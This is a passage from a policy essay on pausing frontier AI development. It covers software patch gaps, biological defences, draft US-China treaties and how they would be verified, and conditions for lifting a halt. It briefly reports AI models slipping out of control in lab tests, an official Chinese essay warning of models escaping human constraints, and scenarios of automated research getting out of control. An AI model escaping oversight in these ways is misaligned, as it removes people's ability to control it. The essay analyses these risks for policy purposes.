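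Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them faster from test versions to the public release. Private fixes are harder for outside programmers to review, and a rushed update can break something. A hospital might reasonably test an update before installing it on equipment patients need, but it should now plan for a delay of hours or days instead of the weeks it might once have allowed.

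Closed software has the same weakness to a lesser extent. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out fixes from finished Windows programs without seeing the source code. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that phones and routers have patch gaps. Many people never update their routers.

The best measure of progress is therefore the share of exposed machines running repaired software. If developers patch 14% of the serious flaws they know about and 60% of users install each patch, only about 8% of the possible repairs are in place. Software companies can count installed updates, and security agencies can scan the internet for old versions. A government that published these figures every week would know whether the extra time from a halt was improving defences.

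### Why biology takes longer

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day. Biological defences need laboratories, factories and trained staff, so few of them can be planned and put into use within a lag of several months.

DNA-order screening is probably the quickest defence to improve. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that some screening software missed them. They had privately warned the screening companies and spent about ten months working with them on an update. The updated software caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. Ten months is quick for biology, but it is longer than any lag AISI measured in cyberattack during 2026.

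Detection means noticing an outbreak early, for example by testing wastewater or samples from air travellers. Most routine tests look for one known germ. Metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, can also find unfamiliar germs, but it costs more and someone has to interpret the results.

Vaccines take longest because researchers usually have to identify the pathogen first. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine in December, nearly 11 months later. The G7 countries have since backed a goal of cutting that time to 100 days. Manufacturing billions of doses would still take longer.

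Respirators and other protective equipment work against almost any airborne disease, so governments can buy them before anyone knows what the threat will be. In early 2020, the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, while health officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion.

| Defence | Status in the United States | Status elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| DNA-order screening | A 2024 framework covered buyers with federal research money. In May 2025 the White House ordered a replacement within 90 days and missed the deadline | Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 |
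| Detection | The CDC, the national public health agency, has programmes to test wastewater and some arriving travellers | Coverage varies widely, and many countries sequence few samples |
| Vaccines | In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million | The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but left the rules on sharing samples of pathogens for later |
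| Protective equipment | A national stockpile exists, but proved far too small in 2020 | The EU set up a shared medical stockpile in 2020 |

Voluntary screening leaves a gap. Members of the main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, have long screened their orders and account for roughly 80% of the market by a common estimate, but a malicious customer can try companies outside the group. International cooperation has also become harder since the United States left the WHO in January 2026.

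While development is halted after a model fails a biology test, the developer can privately tell companies that screen DNA orders which kinds to watch for, and let vetted researchers use the model to work on vaccines and treatments. But it can't build up a stockpile of respirators in four months if countries everywhere are trying to buy them too, so governments need to pay for that kind of defence before any model fails.

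### Using the delay to adapt

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues for organising policy around this kind of preparation. She calls the period between a dangerous ability first appearing in a model and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she accepts that advanced AI could help terrorists cause mass deaths, but thinks that trying to keep such abilities from them indefinitely would fail.

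As any given AI capability gets cheaper to reproduce, a government trying to contain it would have to monitor more and more people, and would eventually be inspecting home computers. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until eventually anyone with a large plot of land would be a suspect.

Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* also compares controls on AI with controls on nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls took treaties, inspections, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and they were enforceable only because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) adds that controlling which models exist and who can use them gets harder as the number of developers grows, and blocks useful applications along with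 harmful ones.

Preparing defences is compatible with a halt. Toner supports limited measures that delay the spread of an ability, such as keeping new frontier models private for a time. She also wants better forecasts of dangerous abilities, because earlier warning, like slower followers, gives more time to prepare. She thought work on biological defences should begin because models were already close to helping novices make known pathogens.

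Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further in making adaptation central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and treat alignment as only one of many protections. They agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

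Glasswing supports Kapoor and colleagues' view that too little effort goes into resilience. Anthropic could scan code far faster than maintainers could repair it, and the repairs would have gone faster if someone had funded them for years. But Kapoor and colleagues also believe that people and organisations change more slowly than AI does. If so, a few months may be too short for a hospital to replace its old systems. Their argument is strongest as a reason to start early, and gives less hope to a country that begins preparing after the test result.

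### Attacks that outrun defences

In some fields, defenders may be unable to develop or deploy protection before an attack does its damage. IFP calls these fields "offense-dominant". It cites research showing that current models can design working viral genomes and answer questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures much better than human virologists. Faster AI progress would leave defenders in such fields even less time to prepare.

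If infections doubled every four days with nothing to slow them, one case would become more than 33 million in 100 days, before even the fastest planned vaccine was ready. If respirators and early detection stretched the doubling time to ten days, the same outbreak would reach only about 1,000 cases in that time. Slowing the spread can therefore give slower defences, such as vaccines, time to help, but respirators and detection systems have to be in place when the outbreak begins.

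Toner accepts that adaptation could fail. Several new threats might arrive together, or someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less hopeful that society could adapt to AI systems that are smarter than humans and trying to take control.

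How much to rely on adaptation should therefore depend on the danger. Most of the important repairs against cyberattack take days or weeks once someone starts, so a halt of a few months can be very valuable if maintainers have enough staff to make them. For engineered diseases, the same few months would be enough for a screening update and perhaps some extra respirators. Governments therefore have a much stronger reason in that case to keep the weights private for as long as they can, even if this seriously disadvantages researchers and competing companies, while they build defences that should have been ready earlier.

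## Agreeing limits between countries and checking them

A country that halts its own developers can wait safely only until its closest foreign rival, which for the United States is China, catches up. If it needs longer than that to prepare its defences or find a technical fix, it has to resume development, accept being overtaken, or persuade the rival to stop too.

### How long one country can wait

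*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States could pause alone for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If only those two countries stopped, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years.

A leader that slows down instead of stopping keeps its lead for longer but doesn't delay its own next abilities any further. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and continues at a fraction s of its former speed, while the rival continues at full speed. The rival draws level after t months, when L + st = t, which gives t = L/(1 − s). A leader that is six months ahead and halves its speed stays in front for 12 months but makes six months' worth of progress in that time, so its next abilities are delayed by six months, the same as with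 a complete stop.

The leader can stop for longer only if something slows the rival. If having fewer chips and less of the leader's work to copy halved the rival's speed, the same leader could stop for 12 months.

Amodei wants an extra year or two, but a six-month lead can't provide that, so he needs a wider lead, a slower rival or China's cooperation.

### Slowing first or pausing first

Amodei's September plan left coordination with authoritarian governments until last, and his November essay hardly mentions it. Lifland infers that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown could be enough to make the risk very small. The AI Futures Project disagrees because it expects the alignment problem to take many years to solve, far longer than the American lead.

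The group would pause first, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race no matter what it was offered, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down.

If the United States pauses before talks begin, it uses up its lead while diplomats negotiate. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, took nine years to agree. Even a deal reached ten times as fast would take nearly 11 months. But if American companies kept racing during the talks, Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect a trick. A short pause with a fixed end date, which the United States would extend only if China matched it, would send much of the same signal while giving up less of the lead.

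### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a full treaty, which the AI Futures Project names as one of two deals worth seeking. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, for decades if necessary, so it is much stricter than a halt over one hacking ability would need to be. Still, any agreement would need some version of the treaty's parts.

The United States and China would form an executive council, which could add other members. The council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of a technical body that coordinates inspections and sets the detailed rules. The limits on training depend on the number of operations:

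| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports its code and data in advance, uses only listed methods, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ | Banned |

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs starting at a hundredth of the compute threshold in the July FRONTIER Act. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in 2025, used about three times the treaty's limit. They chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. People could keep using existing models.

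Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared site. Governments would keep a register of the chips' type, number and location, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Countries outside the treaty normally couldn't buy these chips, which gives them a reason to join.

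### Small groups and falling thresholds

A group with 16 H100s or fewer could work without inspection. With 16 of these chips running at half their peak speed, it could perform 10²² operations in about a week, which would break the reporting rule, and 10²⁴ in about two years, which would break the ban.

The rule stops working as training gets more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, the rate assumed for the treaty, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today will take 10²² in just over four years. At the tenfold and sixtyfold rates discussed earlier, the same reduction would take two years and just over one year, respectively. The technical body would have to keep lowering both the training thresholds and the maximum size of cluster exempt from inspection. Even at the threefold rate, the 16-chip allowance would have to shrink to less than one chip within three years. As Toner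 warned, inspectors would eventually need to watch home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

They would therefore also restrict research. The treaty covers work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading a training run across many small sites, and better AI chips. Research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis could continue. To enforce this, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in the riskiest organisations.

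Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many people. But a few researchers with ordinary computers might find an important new method. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design alone cut training computation about sevenfold.

AI now does some of this research too. The treaty concentrates on training because, in 2025, its authors thought that running existing models would not do much to advance the field. METR has since attributed most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI. A treaty signed today would also have to control what people use finished models for, and the authors accept that this would require more invasive inspection.

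### Responding to violations

Under the treaty, a country accused of cheating would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council could order up to 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, with access to the suspected site within 24 hours. If it found a violation, it could demand extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. The treaty accepts that, as a last resort, countries may take "drastic actions" in self-defence, including pre-emptive ones.

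Because the council needs consensus, the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. The proposed treaty would partly make up for this by having both countries run independent intelligence efforts and receive everything the technical body learns. Enforcement against either country would then rest on the threat that the other might leave the treaty or act alone. A smaller country would have no veto, and a pre-emptive attack on its data centre based on mistaken intelligence could start a war.

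### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a different deal, called Plan A, in a scenario that the group recommends but does not predict. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies in several countries continue development in the meantime, "scaling slowly and safely", according to the plan as quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026).

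Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own AI companies and let the others check its compliance, without a global regulator, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan. The deal would include every country that has a major AI programme or controls part of the chip supply chain. Each side's newest computers would be located where the other could reach them, so a country that broke the agreement would risk losing the hardware it needed to benefit from doing so.

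Plan A would preserve more of AI's benefits than the MIRI treaty, but regulators would have to keep deciding whether the next step was safe, with all the difficulties of judging a safety case. An inspector can check a flat ban on large training runs without making that judgement. Plan A puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5–20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it did happen.

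### How inspectors would check

The first step is to count the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the best lithography machines. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record most new chips before anyone could hide them, though they would also need access to China's own chip makers. Chips already sold are harder to find, especially those smuggled into China.

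Next, inspectors would monitor the large data centres. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can easily find a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents from its size and power use, and probably one with 10,000. Counting the chips from outside is much less exact. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger site, for example, had a wide range.

Inspectors therefore need to get inside data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of everything that enters and leaves a data centre as highly feasible within two years. Existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough if both sides could monitor them. Nuclear inspection already works this way on a large scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

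The third step, checking what the chips are doing, is the least developed. A data centre's operator could declare each job, and inspectors could rerun a sample to check that the results match. Inspectors could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training by 2025 methods required chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model did. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from running a finished model, because the model spends much of the training run producing attempts, which looks like ordinary use.

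Monitoring would require fewer inspectors if secure chips reported their own activity. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could withstand covert tampering by a capable government. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site, or owners would have to switch their chips off.

Finally, intelligence agencies could use satellites, intercepted messages and purchase records to look for undeclared sites. The MIRI treaty would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, because a worker inside a secret project may be outsiders' only source of information about it.

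| Step | What exists today | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Company sales records and export licences, but no international register | Smuggled chips and those sold before counting began |
| Monitoring large data centres | Satellite images; cameras and guards that work for the owner | How many chips are inside, unless inspectors can enter |
| Checking use | Companies' own logs; methods for outside checks are immature | Training disguised as permitted work |
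| Intelligence gathering | National agencies, with no treaty to protect whistleblowers | Small sites with loyal staff |

In August 2026, IFP was still recommending that the US government and industry form a consortium to prototype verification tools, set up hardware for testing them, and build one fully verifiable data centre. It also wanted intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor other countries' computing power without their help. None of this needs China's agreement, so a government could start well before any talks succeed.

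### What a small hidden site could do

Scher and colleagues are unsure whether authorities could find a site with 1,000 H100s, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. On their assumptions about speed, 1,000 hidden H100s could reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days, and 100 could reach it in about four months. In a year, 1,000 could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, ten times the number used to train DeepSeek-V3.

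Plan A replies that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. This is a good answer if the danger is that a cheat will reach superintelligence first, but a weaker one if the danger is one particular ability, because a slow project can still reach it. The remaining 1% is also a lot of hardware. One per cent of Nvidia's expected 2026 output alone is equivalent to 230,000 H100s, though it might be spread among many small owners.

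A small site can also run a model that someone else has trained. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model the size of Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, at one byte per parameter. A treaty could therefore prevent or delay more dangerous models, but defenders would still have to deal with hacking abilities that have already spread.

### Where the United States and China stand

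The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but not yet about limits. During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, they agreed to begin a dialogue on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* says this would end a two-year freeze on direct talks about AI safety. In September they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

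US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China should each be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving their models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that no public statement specified who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has one body clearly in charge of assessing frontier AI risks, so a warning could reach an office with no power to act on it.

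The channel may not cover a failed test, since nothing has gone wrong yet. An American official might also hesitate to report one for fear of tipping off Chinese developers. The two sides would need to agree in advance which test results to report and how much detail to give.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions. Bessent also said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. The new American rule on rented chips took effect on the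 day of the meeting. The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Neither the Chinese nor the American government has accepted the case for slowing down. In September, Beijing said the American companies' calls for a slowdown came from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*. Its suspicion is understandable, since Amodei also wrote in his essay that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. Trump refused too, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

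Some Chinese officials may still be worried about the technology itself. In November, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay makes it easier for Chinese officials to discuss limits without seeming to give in to the United States, though it is not a negotiating position.

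*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a modest dialogue in which senior officials and technical experts exchange good practice on shared dangers such as cyberattacks, without discussing export controls or open-source policy. This might keep the talks going, but it would exclude the most important subject during a halt, whether Chinese companies publish the weights of equally capable models.

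### Wider agreements

Other governments have made broader but weaker promises. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could still help, because a follower may appear in a country outside any American or Chinese agreement.

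Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A UN framework would give smaller countries a say that the MIRI treaty does not guarantee them. But a year is longer than the lags AISI measured, so the framework would come too late for a halt that began today.

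### Intrusion and concentration of power

Both plans would give governments new power over private research. Under the MIRI treaty, foreign inspectors could read a company's training code and data, and officials could stop a scientist from publishing an idea. In the United States, blocking publication could conflict with freedom of speech. American law already treats some privately produced information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, but the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. A government that wanted to watch its critics could also misuse lists of researchers and records of who uses which computers.

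Scher and colleagues offer some protections. Inspectors could not take data away from a training site, military sites could rely more on technical monitoring and less on foreign visitors, and very few individuals own enough chips to come under the rules. But Scher and colleagues' main reply is that the current path is worse, because a private company will probably build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology.

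This reply is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon and thinks its makers could control it. Someone who doubts either would see decades of monitoring as the more certain danger. The objection is much weaker against an agreement that covers only the largest data centres and expires after a year unless both sides renew it.

The treaty would also concentrate power in the United States and China, which would decide who else could join the council. Other countries would have to follow rules they had no vote on. Plan A's national regulators would leave each country more control, although the countries with the most chips would still have the most influence.

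Past treaties suggest that some countries would refuse to join or would cheat. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea built them after leaving. Scher and colleagues consider even one such failure intolerable in a treaty on superintelligence. An imperfect treaty would be much more useful against hacking or biological misuse, because the danger from these grows with the number of people capable of them.

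### A smaller first agreement

The United States and China could begin with a promise that is easy to check, such as requiring developers to keep a model's weights private for six months after it reaches a certain score on a shared hacking test. Inspectors or trusted laboratories would need to run the test, but no one would have to search for hidden data centres, because anyone could see if a company published the weights early.

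China would probably want something in return, such as easier access to chips or a matching halt by American companies, especially since Xi has supported open weights. The agreement would not stop either country from using its models in secret. But the strongest open-weight models come from companies that Beijing can give orders to, so the agreement would delay people who rely on downloading them, even in countries that had not signed it.

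## Deciding when to lift, narrow or extend a halt

Many halts have no clear end point, unlike a promise to keep a model's weights private for six months. The Commerce Department's June order included no test for lifting it, and OpenAI's rule for the Critical level requires safeguards that nobody may yet know how to specify. Whoever starts a halt should write down, on the same day, what would end it. Later, the company will have lost money and officials will have staked their reputations on the danger, so both will have reasons to bend the standard.

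### Four reasons to end a halt

| Reason | Evidence to ask for | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| A fix works | Outsiders fail to defeat it in tests the developer hasn't seen | Resuming work on models that use the fix |
| Defences are in place | Most exposed systems run repaired software, or the equivalent for other dangers | General release, but not necessarily training a stronger model |
| Others have the ability | A model that anyone can get is as dangerous as the halted one | Ending the restrictions meant to keep the ability from attackers |
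| Another month costs more than it prevents | A published estimate of both | Switching to a cheaper restriction |

The tests of a fix have to be new, because the developer may have tuned its protections to pass the old ones, and there have to be many of them. If 300 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate is probably below 1%, but an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once in 500 attempts. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a protected AI system that paid testers attacked for about 3,000 hours. None of them defeated it on all ten test cases, but several people did so within five days when the developers opened the challenge to the public.

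An absence of incidents during the halt is much weaker evidence because, as Finke points out, it doesn't show that development would be safe without the restrictions.

For the last reason, the decision-maker should compare the cost of one more month with the harm that month would prevent. Suppose, using invented figures, that each month of a halt costs $1 billion and prevents $3 billion of expected harm while nobody else has the capability. If a follower then publishes an equally dangerous model and the benefit drops to $300 million a month, the decision-maker should end or narrow the halt, even though the earlier months were worth their cost.

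### Setting the terms at the start

Company policies cover stopping development in more detail than what happens next. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Meta's rule on halting development a score of 50%. The rule includes a clear commitment to stop and a four-step process, but little detail on how Meta would contain the model or withdraw one already in use.

Treaties have the same gap. Finke reviewed agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and found none that specified what achievement would end the agreement. Most only set out how a dissatisfied country could leave. For a treaty that limits training compute, Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it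 end. After an extraordinary event, a member could also withdraw with four months' notice, about the time the fastest builders have needed to put up a frontier data centre.

Five years is far too long for a halt over one hacking ability, but a developer could go through the same two stages more quickly. If nobody can yet say what a good fix would look like, the halt order can give named people 30 days to write the standard.

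The first review should come before the earliest date a follower is likely to catch up, which for cyberattack means within four months. The order should also name the person who will decide, and a deputy. Otherwise a company may assume it can resume while officials assume it is waiting for them. Where the law lets a government body block a model, the person who decides should be an official of that body, for the reasons given earlier.

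Someone also has to choose what happens if no decision is made. According to Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause, because a pause implies that development resumes automatically, whereas a moratorium lasts until society decides to end it. Critics worry that society might never do so. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites Germany, which shut its oldest nuclear reactors in 2011 under a three-month moratorium and never restarted them. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* suggests that bans persist because the coalition that won the ban still exists when it is due to expire, while the industry that opposed it has less money and influence.

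If society could repair the damage from lifting a halt too early, the halt should lapse unless the decision-maker renews it and gives reasons. If the damage might be permanent, the halt should continue until the decision-maker approves ending it.

### Completing the hypothetical case

In the case introduced earlier, the follower publishes its model after 6 months, the defences take 9 and the leader's fix takes 12.

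Now suppose controls on chips, rented computing and copying delay the follower until month 10. Halving the follower's computing power would cause about the same delay if algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year.

| Case | Follower's model | Defences | Leader's fix | Time without defences | Time without a fix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No controls | Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 12 | 3 months | 6 months |
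| Controls delay the follower | Month 10 | Month 9 | Month 12 | None | 2 months |
| Controls work, but defences are two months late | Month 10 | Month 11 | Month 12 | 1 month | 2 months |

With the controls, defences arrive only a month early, so officials should keep pressing for repairs even if the controls seem to be working.

The leader can lift parts of the halt before month 12. Once defences are ready in month 9, it can release the model generally, because most of the attacks the model makes possible should then fail. If the follower's model comes out in month 6, the leader should widen access for defenders immediately, since attackers will no longer need the leader's model.

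Deciding whether to start the next training run is harder. A stronger model might have abilities that nobody has prepared for, which is a reason to wait for the fix. But without controls, the follower catches up in month 6 and could be well ahead by month 12.

Even in month 12, the leader's fix protects nobody from the follower's model unless the follower adopts it. Adopting a filter wouldn't be enough, because anyone who downloaded the follower's weights could leave it out. A fix that changes how a model is trained might hold up better after the weights are published, but the follower would need it before training finished. The leader should therefore share partial fixes as it develops them, and could offer to pay a small laboratory's monitoring costs. The two-month gap in the second case matters only if the follower is willing to cooperate.

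### How the answer differs between dangers

In a letter in the summer of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders argued that AI development should pause, citing AI models that slipped out of control during tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and a Stanford team's use of AI to create new viruses. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) replied that these events were hardly a reason to pause. Losing control of a model and using AI to create viruses are different dangers, so the conditions for ending a halt should depend on which one prompted it.

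| | Cyberattack | Biological weapons | Automated research that slips out of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would justify lifting the halt | Repairs installed on most exposed systems | Strong safeguards for hosted use; physical defences before publishing weights | Strong evidence that people can keep the models under control |
| If a follower catches up | Withholding the model achieves little | Withholding it may still help | The leader's own model is no safer |
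| If nobody decides | The halt lapses | The halt on publishing weights continues | The halt continues |

A halt over cyberattack capability should be short and should narrow as repairs progress. The decision-maker can set a target in advance, such as repaired software on 90% of the most exposed machines. Extending the halt makes sense if no follower has the capability yet and repairs are still arriving quickly. If maintainers have stopped making progress for lack of staff, hiring engineers would help more than extending the halt by another month.

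When a halt is due to biological-weapons risk, the developer can resume some uses long before others. Most customers never need help with dangerous organisms, so a hosted version that reliably refuses such requests could go on sale early. The weights should stay private until physical defences exist. If a rival publishes its weights first, they should still stay private unless testers have checked that the developer's own model adds nothing to the rival's at any step of making a weapon.

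With automated research, the danger begins inside the company, and the public has nothing like a software update to protect itself. A follower that makes progress could also have an accident. If each of two developers has an independent 10% chance of losing control of its models, the chance that at least one does is 19%.

A follower that refuses to stop can change what the leader should do. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence. In his invented numbers, the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, you have a reason to rush too. If the rival will wait, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so waiting is better for you even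 without an enforced treaty. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and cooperation is easier in it than in a prisoner's dilemma. The leader should therefore find out whether the rival would stop before treating the rival's progress as a reason to resume.

### Time for safety research and the benefits people lose

Carlsmith's main argument for slowing down is that safety research, including research done by AI, takes time. If developers don't have enough time at each stage to make the next stage safe, they will eventually build something they can't control. He wants restraint to work in stages, with a way to approve each step once it is safe enough.

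But he also rejects very high fixed standards, such as a formal proof of safety or near-universal agreement among experts. Waiting has its own risks, so he would weigh the benefit of each extra year against the harm. He estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year and that dangers other than AI, such as nuclear war, carry perhaps a 0.1% annual risk of ending civilisation or permanently ruining its future. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 percentage points (if the aim is to protect humanity's future) and 1 percentage point (if only people alive today count).

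A year that cut the risk from 20% to 18% would easily pass both tests, but one that cut it from 5% to 4.8% would pass only the first.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the strongest case against a long wait. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and notes that 170,000 people die every day. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average, and successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400. Launching immediately with a chance *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk below about 97%. When he adds safety research that lowers the risk over time, waiting usually becomes worthwhile, but for less than ten years.

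Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today. Carlsmith considers leaving out future generations a glaring moral omission and thinks Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% is too high. If future people are counted, he expects that a well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence for at least a few years. Both agree that the rate of safety progress matters more than the initial level of risk.

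Nobody has measured that rate, but Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models how much depends on it. In the model, racing to AI that surpasses top experts carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that restricts research compute and delays the final stage by a year raises that chance by 5.4 percentage points, because people live with dangerous models for longer. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a company that spends 7.5 months only on safety research, then resumes development with about 40% of its compute on safety, cuts the chance to 8%. These figures rest on judgements by the AI Futures Project, but they suggest that a review should check whether the halt has produced methods that work on new tests. If months of halted development have produced none, the case for extending the halt to do more research is weaker.

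The lost benefits are also small at first. In an interview summarised by Reed, one researcher says society could spend years learning to use existing models better even if nobody trained new ones. Bostrom's argument concerns deaths from a long delay to superintelligence. It hardly applies to a halt of a few months over a model's hacking ability, which would do far less harm.

### Losing the lead to someone less careful

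Carlsmith considers losing a lead a real drawback, and thinks safety advocates have been too reluctant to admit that a halt could favour authoritarian governments. He worries most about research on methods, which is much harder to monitor than chips. Assuming algorithmic progress near the low end of the estimates discussed earlier, he concludes that a large group of countries could probably maintain a halt for at least a few years, but doubts that it could last for decades. At the higher rates, it would last for less time.

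A follower may slow down when it has less to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind but takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Both figures are assumptions from the AI Futures Project. In the model, they require about 81% of the follower's initial progress to come from the leader's work. GLM-5.3's quick arrival after Claude Mythos Preview suggests a smaller slowdown, though its developer, Z.ai, could also have learned from other models.

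The time available to discover cheating and respond also shrinks during a long halt. In Gan's model, both countries stop development but keep acquiring chips. A follower that secretly resumed at the start would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, but after two years it would need only 5.7. In this example, both countries would have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring cost half as much. Plan A's proposed pause would last five years, so its monitoring would have to be much cheaper or its limits on chips much tighter.

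An international halt is also difficult to lift in stages. A domestic regulator can read a company's safety case in confidence. Carlsmith expects that if an international body read it, the United States would assume that its secrets would reach China, and any hidden Chinese project could use them. The countries may therefore have more trouble agreeing on who may resume development than agreeing to the halt.

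The argument that a halt would lose the lead is strongest when a capable rival is close behind, has its own chips and won't stop. It is much weaker when the rival depends on copying the leader, or when the leader's own model is the main danger.

### The sudden jump when a halt ends

The other common objection to long halts is that progress could jump afterwards, because a halted company can stockpile chips and unused methods. Lifland calls the unused methods a software overhang.

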